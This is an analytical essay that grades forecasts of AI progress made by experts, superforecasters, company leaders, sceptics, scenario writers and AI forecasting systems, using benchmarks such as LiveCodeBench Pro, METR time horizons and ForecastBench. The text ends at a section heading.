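LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast how well AI would score on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the experts' figure for 2030 about five years early. The superforecasters disagreed widely among themselves, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

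Todd puts AI's best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. The difference may come from another version of the problem set or a later model. Both figures are far above the forecasts for 2026. Todd's own forecast was 23%, well above the average among experts, superforecasters and the public.

This miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five.

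Luck matters a good deal with only 15 problems. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would solve between three and seven about five times in six. Because the question is about the best score to date, unlucky results don't offset lucky ones.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most and that experts did better. The gap between experts and the public is clear on FrontierMath, but the gap between experts and superforecasters is much less clear in LEAP than in the XPT. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agree and that superforecasters expect slightly less progress overall, although the superforecasters' median for METR time horizons in 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'.

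### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

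In September 2026, about a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's agents solved the problem with a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If that settles the question, the experts' 20% probability for 2030 gets a Brier score of 0.64 and their 60% for 2040 gets 0.16. Superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities, so neither expertise nor a forecasting record made much difference in predicting one of the largest surprises so far.

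Individual experts differed far more. The most optimistic quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, for a Brier score of 0.25 or better. The most sceptical quarter gave 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse. Murphy and colleagues found the same on other questions, where disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Knowing that a forecast came from an AI expert therefore doesn't narrow down its likely value much.

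The prize rules make the scoring less certain. Nobody can receive a prize until at least two years after publication, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven. Many sceptical respondents argued that this delay made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. If the question required an official award, the answer for 2027 would be no, and even 2030 could be too soon. Some of the lowest forecasts may therefore have been reasonable under a strict reading of the question, even though the mathematics arrived much sooner than most people expected.

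Many sceptics also relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, or about 4% a year. At that constant rate, the chance of anyone solving another problem after the survey would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' median answers for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%. They may have reached these numbers in other ways, but for the next five years their forecast looks like the old human rate applied to AI. One solution is very little data for estimating a rate, and it came before AI could contribute much to this kind of mathematics.

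The written arguments show more clearly what people got wrong. Sceptics said that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought AI would need a new design to produce new ideas. Optimists pointed to rapid progress on benchmarks and noted that computers can check mathematics. Todd, who gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027, had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. In mathematics, at least, benchmark progress was a better guide to research ability than the sceptics believed.

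AI researchers as a whole were even further off. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved math problem like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, some 28 years too late. By comparison, LEAP's answers imply a median in the late 2030s.

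The two surveys differ too much to show that LEAP chose better experts. They took place about nine months apart and worded the question differently. LEAP counted substantial assistance from AI, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone. The researchers' median of 2054 also can't be scored in the same way as LEAP's percentages, because it doesn't show how much probability they gave to 2026.

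### Why superforecasters gave AI less chance in 2022

One explanation for the superforecasters' forecasts is that they usually start from a base rate, and they took it from a period when progress was slower. The XPT teams' written summaries support this. Hadshar quotes a team that attributed its disagreement about advanced AI to the fact that some people extrapolated from the last year or two, while others took "the long view" of about 75 years of research and many failed predictions.

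The forecasts of what goes into AI point the same way. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, compares them with the default figures in a model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends:

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
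| Yearly growth in that spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was just over half of what Epoch AI thinks a developer had already spent a year earlier. Both groups expected spending to grow much more slowly than it does in Epoch AI's model. Reliance on slow base rates therefore better explains why everyone underestimated AI than why the groups differed, although the superforecasters' figures were lower.

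The same reliance on base rates presumably helped superforecasters on the many questions where nothing happened, and the trend rule, also a kind of base rate, beat most individuals in the tournament. The difficulty is choosing which period to take the base rate from. Seventy-five years of AI research include long periods with little progress, but larger models brought rapid gains in the few years before 2022, and forecasters had to decide which was more like the next three years.

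Lack of knowledge about AI is another possible cause. Some participants later said that most people in the tournament knew little about machine learning. People on both sides made this complaint, and one participant thought that many of those most worried about AI understood it only superficially. These recollections are weak evidence, partly because teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, as a participant commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

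Larger surveys better test whether knowing more about AI leads people to expect faster progress. If it did, computer scientists and staff at AI companies should have predicted faster progress than economists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, and few were statistically significant. The researchers surveyed in ESPAI knew machine learning well and still put the mathematics milestone decades too late. Technical knowledge may be enough to explain why experts expect more than the public does, but additional knowledge doesn't seem to lead experts to predict faster progress or to forecast more accurately.

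Contact with experts did not persuade the superforecasters either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views about threats to humanity. This would be strong evidence against ignorance as the cause of the disagreement if the discussion had been good, but participants recalled hasty notes and waits of a week or more for replies. 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many superforecasters may never have had a proper argument with someone who knew the field.

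The experts' expertise is also open to question. The institute selected them by their publications and work history in a relevant field, which didn't have to include building AI systems. Only five domain experts answered the XPT's main question about AGI, and nine answered one about a less demanding kind of advanced AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each. The median of five answers is the middle one, so replacing one or two people could change it a lot. More experts may have answered the benchmark questions.

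Weak expertise would explain why the experts underestimated AI, but not why they did better than the superforecasters. Selection might explain that. People who study AI as a threat probably already expect it to advance quickly, and those who stayed for the full four months may have been the most convinced. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. If selection is the main reason, the experts forecast AI better more because the views they already held were closer to the truth than because of any skill at predicting the next benchmark score.

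Many superforecasters also distrusted hype. Several XPT teams noted that predictions about AI had usually been too optimistic, citing Ray Kurzweil's as an example. This is a fair reading of the record up to 2022, and more suspicion would have improved everyone's forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture. But it made their AI forecasts less accurate when progress began to outrun expectations. There was contrary evidence at the time, as one team pointed out that machine-learning research had recently been reaching milestones early.

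In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. On LEAP's question about the problems, the more optimistic respondents treated this as strong evidence, while the sceptics mostly ignored or dismissed it. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from producing anything serious on the problems. OpenAI solved one of the problems 20 months after DeepMind's statement. DeepMind's claim was a better guide than the president's, but one case doesn't show that such claims are generally reliable.

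Sarma and colleagues report that the Hypermind forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest underestimated progress by the widest margins, and that by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved while superforecasters had not. Steinhardt's second-year evidence about those two groups comes largely from the XPT, so treating it as independent support for the gap between them would count the same result twice.

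These explanations are compatible, and nobody has run an experiment to separate them, such as giving some superforecasters a thorough briefing on AI trends before they forecast. The best-supported explanation is that people in both groups relied on rates of progress that were too slow, and the least supported is that the experts did better because they understood the technology better.

### Questions on which superforecasters expect more

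Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. In LEAP's second survey, the groups gave similar forecasts about AI-discovered drugs for 2027 and 2030, but for 2040 the median superforecaster expected such drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. Many of those who gave lower forecasts stressed that approval takes over ten years and that some companies are slow to adopt new methods. The question won't resolve until the 2040s, so the superforecasters' optimism may prove as mistaken as the experts' was about hydrogen.

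In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters also expected AI to reach a METR time horizon of eight hours sooner than experts did. They may have learned from their earlier misses. Some of the change could also come from a different mix of respondents, since most of the 2026 superforecasters may not have taken part in 2022.

How to describe superforecasters' current views is disputed. LEAP's fifth survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecaster network, objects to calling the answers "bullish" and argues that the full report is more cautious than the institute's summary.

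Murphy and colleagues also checked whether good forecasters tend to expect slower AI progress. They divided LEAP's public respondents by their accuracy in earlier studies and found that neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. The superforecasters' low AI forecasts in 2022 therefore probably came from that group's beliefs about AI at the time rather than from forecasting skill. Raising every superforecaster's AI forecast to correct for the XPT could overshoot on questions where the group has already changed its mind.

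## Company leaders, scenario writers, sceptics and AI systems as forecasters

The XPT and LEAP put the same questions to every forecaster, but the people whose AI forecasts make the news mostly choose their own questions, and their hit rates vary widely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models alone won't lead to AGI, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. AI Forecast Ledger is an unsigned website that grades the loudest public predictions about AI. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by August 2026 and found that only one came true.

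Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions. The ledger's five settled predictions were all that AI would do something new, so answering "no" to each would have been right four times out of five. Marcus mostly predicted that things would stay the same. Of the 17 predictions listed in Marcus's *Review of past predictions*, nine were that something would "continue", such as made-up answers or copyright lawsuits, and five more were that something would not happen or would barely happen.

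Forecasters can also leave out questions they would have got wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published a set of predictions on 1 January 2018. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he nearly included a date by which the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but dropped it because he knew little about cryptocurrency. If he had published it, his record would now be worse, even though his beliefs would have been the same.

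The same scoring rule can apply to optimists and sceptics. A claim counts if it states that something will or won't happen by a given date. It is right only if its plain meaning matches events at that date, and it shows skill only if a prediction of "nothing changes" would have been wrong.

### Company leaders

In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* (Otago Daily Times) reports a looser forecast from the same interview. Asked about AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, Musk answered "probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026.

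Musk missed both dates. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents in August 2026 were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests on their own. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month later, so the forecast looks better if "smarter" means better at mathematics, but Musk didn't limit it to one subject.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more specific forecast in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Programmers, he added, would still decide what to build and check that the design was secure.

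The first claim had a deadline of September 2025, and the ledger marks it as missed. That is right if "the code" means all the code that people and machines write. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant only Anthropic's, the target would be much easier to reach and the result much harder for outsiders to check. The twelve-month claim isn't a forecast under the rules Mullins used for old predictions, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

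The ledger also lists as missed the forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select an item from a drop-down menu. He makes an exception for coding agents, which did work, but nothing comparable appeared for other jobs. A lenient grader could call the forecast a partial success because of the coding agents.

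In the same talk, Amodei put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence in a larger claim, that in two, three or perhaps four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. At 75%, this forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.06 if it came true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it didn't. Few public claims by company leaders can be scored this way.

### Sceptics

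Most of Marcus's 2025 predictions were correct when read in their plain meaning. AGI did not arrive in 2025, language models still made things up, and few if any radiologists lost their jobs to AI. But someone who assumed nothing would change would have given the same answer to nearly all of them, so his score of 16 out of 17 is weak evidence of skill. One prediction was more specific. Marcus said that in 2025 no AI would solve more than four of the hard tasks in a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus counts this prediction as correct, but the bet runs to the end of 2027, so it doesn't show that Brundage expected AI to solve more than four in 2025.

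Marcus's earlier record depends heavily on who grades it. He considers all seven of his main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money". A critic who graded them at his request gave him 3.25 out of 7, and could see a case for 4 but thought 5 would be a serious stretch. Marcus predicted 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, and the critic counted more than 20. He also predicted "no massive advance", giving GPT-5 as the example of such an advance. GPT-5 did not appear in 2024, but OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the critic considered these a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Marcus replied that he deserved credit for choosing GPT-5 as his yardstick when most people expected it soon.

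Marcus admits some misses. For example, he doubted that OpenAI would manage another large funding round, but it raised money at a valuation above $150 billion.

Brooks's predictions cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to review them every January until 2050. In his eighth review, he concludes that they held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

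Most of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists 43 events, and only nine have a date by which the event should have happened. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. For example, Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He already counts this as correct, although he now thinks such robots are much further away. His record is therefore good evidence against the faster forecasts he was answering, but weaker evidence about when anything will arrive.

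Two of Brooks's verdicts are generous. One is on his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling it, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction as worded hasn't yet come true.

Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have happened but depends on human help that the companies don't advertise, and Waymo's staff do advise its cars remotely when they get stuck. Most people would still call the service driverless, so a grader who holds Amodei to the plain meaning of "the code"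 should hold Brooks to the plain meaning of "driverless" and count his prediction as wrong by at least six years.

Mathematics in 2026 is one of the few subjects on which the baseline forecast of "nothing changes" clearly failed. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus, a leading sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". The head of Google DeepMind had also been close with his January 2025 remark about a Millennium Prize problem. The optimists beat the baseline on mathematics and Marcus did not, but the optimists were wrong about agents and general intelligence in 2025, as the sceptics had predicted.

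### How late company leaders have been

Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasters over the previous 18 months found that company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic about AI, "and only a little", while nearly everyone else expected too little. In the ledger, the leaders missed nearly everything. Both results can be right, because a forecast that comes true four months late is a complete miss when judged by its deadline but still quite a good guide to the future.

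Todd offers a rule for adjusting these claims. Whatever leaders said would happen in six months, a listener should have expected in six to 18. Taken as a multiplier, this means that the real wait is between one and three times as long as the stated one. This is how the rule applies to the claims above, with the DeepMind remark added:

| Claim | Leader's own deadline | Latest date under Todd's rule | Position in December 2026 |
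|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Mid-2029 | Not true across all subjects |
| Google DeepMind's head, January 2025: a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | Mid-2029 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Altman, early 2025: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | True mainly of coding |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | Depends on whose code counts |
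| Amodei, March 2025: Nobel-level AI in many fields | March 2029 | March 2037 | Open |

Only the Millennium problem clearly fits the rule. A rival company solved it, in 20 months instead of 18. The deadline for the 90% claim has passed, but there is no agreed way to count the world's code. The other three predictions have at least another year left, so they can't yet count for or against the rule.

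The rule is also very loose for large claims. Six to 18 months is a useful range for planning next year, but the same multiplier puts Amodei's Nobel-level AI anywhere from March 2027 to March 2037. Todd may instead have meant a delay of up to a year, whatever the original horizon. On that reading, Musk's claim would have to come true by the end of December 2026. The two readings give almost the same answer for six-month claims, which is probably why the difference doesn't show up in recent experience.

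Todd drew the rule from a period when AI progress sped up, which makes forecasts that were too optimistic at the start look more accurate. The rule would have failed badly for physical technology. Brooks wrote several of his 2018 predictions in response to Musk's claims about SpaceX, and made them much more cautious than Musk's. Progress has been even slower than Brooks predicted. SpaceX's Starship rocket, for example, had not reached orbit eight years later.

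### One-year predictions in the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has the most useful record of self-chosen predictions, because it has published about ten a year since 2018, never edits the wording and explains every verdict. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

The writers grade their own predictions and have a lot of leeway in how they count partial hits. Their hit rate is 48% if every partial hit counts as a miss and 67% if every one counts as a hit. The gap is much wider for the 2025 predictions, where two hits, five partial hits and three misses give a rate of 20% or 70%.

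These hit rates are more impressive than Marcus's 94%, because most of the predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing or spending passing a particular figure. Someone who predicted that none of the 69 would happen would have been right about 33% of the time if partial hits count as hits, and 52% if they count as misses. The writers were therefore much more accurate than that person if partial hits count as hits, and about as accurate if they don't. Even the lower hit rate suggests real knowledge if events like these usually happen, say, one time in five, but nobody recorded a baseline.

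The report's accuracy varied widely by subject. In an analysis of its 2018–2024 predictions that gave half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on what AI companies and their customers would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The writers attributed most misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Other predictions named the right trend but the wrong company. These forecasters expected deals and government actions too early in the same years that benchmark forecasters expected gains in test scores too late, so applying a single correction to all AI forecasts would make one group's forecasts less accurate.

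### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI could progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It makes many numerical predictions for specific dates, so people began grading it within a year.

Its writers compare the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario has AI reaching a certain score 12 months after publication and the real score arrives after 16, progress ran at 12/16, or 75%, of the scenario's speed. They calculate this for each numerical prediction and average the results. Their first grading, in early 2026, put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which they later revised to 70–90%. At 90%, something the scenario places 24 months after publication would take about 27 months, and at 70% it would take about 34. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate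 forecasts of the period.

The average depends on the method. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was close to schedule, so they raised the mean. The writers preferred the category figure because they thought computing power was less central than what AI can do. Before the second grading, they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. At least one of these had been too high, since the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best system scored 74.5%. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the change in what they graded.

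Some real figures have been higher than the scenario's. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Other parts of the scenario have not happened, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

An independent tracker instead sorts 53 of the scenario's predictions into categories:

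| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups add up to 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, but 22 of the other 26 have no verdict yet. Among the 31 with a verdict, 27 (87%) are on schedule or better. That figure is too high, partly because predictions that are "on track" can still fail. The person who runs the tracker also writes that most of the predictions about AI's abilities are running late, yet only four of the 53 are labelled "behind". Predictions about security did better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI does so in the scenario.

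The 51% and 70–90% figures are compatible because they measure different things. If the world moved at exactly 80% of the scenario's speed, every prediction would come true late, but a tracker with broad categories might still classify most of them as on track.

### A most-likely path and a median

The writers of *AI 2027* meant it as a most-likely path, which statisticians call the mode, and a reader should grade that differently from a median. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for when some milestone will arrive:

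| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later | 47% | – |

This forecaster's most likely single year for the milestone is 2027, but the median is 2030. A scenario based on the mode would use 2027. The forecaster expects the milestone to come later than that four times out of five, because it could be delayed by decades but can't be early by more than a few months. A late result would therefore be no evidence of over-optimism. If the scenario used the median, late results should happen only half the time.

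By this standard, a pace of 70–90% is roughly what writers with such a distribution should have expected. But a mode that usually comes too early is a poor guide to dates, and it can't be refuted by events running behind schedule. Grading the forecast fairly requires the full distribution, which shows how much probability the forecaster gave to anything as slow or as fast as what happened.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years later, a grader found three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The essay did best on investment, which grew faster than it had predicted. The grader marked as wrong its prediction that openly available models would fade and that the leading US companies' secrets would give them a lasting advantage, since Chinese open models were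 only about three to six months behind. The grader conceded that the prediction has held on a narrower reading, in which only the best models stay private.

These verdicts provide little evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. The predictions whose dates have passed are mostly about inputs, such as computing power and money, while the essay's disputed claim is that those inputs will lead to AI that can do a researcher's job.

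### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts with probabilities attached on 14 January 2026, so readers can check their calibration as well as their accuracy. The longest METR time horizon at 50% success was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

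Within weeks, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. But of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once.

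The Information reported a time horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra in September. If that is right, the METR time horizon had reached roughly 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range, with more than three months of the year left. A calibrated forecaster should see a result that high one time in five. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give about 80 hours at the end of December. The January median was clearly too low, but the revised guess could turn out too high.

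Cotra also chose five easier tasks, with about an 80% chance each that AI could do them by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. By mid-August they stood as follows:

| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
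| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not close |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

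Cotra judges that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected. The forecast about the mathematics paper, like the METR forecast, looked too cautious within months, although several people replied that AI could find the proof but could not yet explain it well enough to publish.

Taken together, Cotra's forecasts look well calibrated. If they are, we should expect AI to have done four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, it had done three of the easier ones, including one marked "probably", and arguably one of the harder ones. Ten related tasks are too little evidence to establish calibration, but one surprising success in mathematics isn't a reason to discard the other forecasts. Cotra's forecasts for the previous year also erred in both directions, somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

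Cotra also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. If AI does these tasks early, that therefore doesn't mean it will do everything else early.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now answer forecasting questions, and unlike company leaders, they don't choose which ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Computers generate "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and often need judgement about a single event.

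In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions too. LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to pass superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert had expected this by 2030, so these forecasts may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

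The comparison behind this parity is indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems face newer ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that when many systems are tested often, one of them has a good chance of passing by luck, and that the questions settled so far skew towards short horizons and plentiful data. It also says that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on market questions, which was true in early 2026 but is now out of date.

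Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. These are the average scores of its team of leading AI systems against the professionals, where zero means equal and a negative number means the professionals did better:

| Season | AI team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
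| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the AI team gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means a difference of less than 1%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

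A small gap on about a hundred questions doesn't prove that the professionals and the AI team forecast equally well. Metaculus gives a 95% range of −4.87 to +2.37 for the spring result, so either side could have a modest lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the AI team's wins were often larger.

AI systems also do well against the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in a large Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. But rankings against the public can overstate a system's skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simpler system that placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring contest. It also placed 33rd, below the middle, against the 54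 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

None of these results shows skill at forecasting AI progress. Metaculus's 99 shared questions in the spring covered 17 subjects, or about six each if spread evenly, which is too few to rank anyone on AI alone. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

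Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a special problem with AI questions. One in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, and a run of misses in the same direction could come from a single unexpected acceleration. But the AI systems may also have inherited the human habit of expecting little change. Metaculus instructs its own test systems to remember that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice about elections and wars, but the same reliance on slow rates of change led people to underestimate AI in the XPT. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. Many forecasts of AGI are conditional, for example on companies continuing to buy more computing power.

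AI systems have even less of a long-range record. The spring questions at Metaculus all resolved within about five months, and a system can appear on ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Researchers could test longer horizons immediately by asking an old model about events after its training ended. For example, they could have a model from 2023 make a three-year forecast about 2026 and score it the same day. But that score would measure the weaker 2023 model, and the systems that now match professionals will have no three-year record until 2029.

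## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

The same group of forecasters can give very different answers to nearly the same question. The clearest evidence comes from ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, because the survey randomly assigned wordings to respondents.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, which is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. It tells both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as jury service. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* points out that "every task" is a very demanding standard, since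 it includes physical work.

These are the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

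An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, but the researchers forecast it about 70 to 100 years later. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that differences between the two groups explain the gap.

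Part of the gap may come from the preceding questions. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asks when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. Thinking about a surgeon's work may remind respondents of obstacles they wouldn't think of if asked only about "every task". The survey can't separate this effect from the effect of the definition.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently. They write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption, so the question excludes deployment, though some respondents may have considered it anyway.

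Most summaries quote only the HLMI date. When AI Impacts announced its 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, it acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the headline figure.

### A year for each probability or a probability for each year

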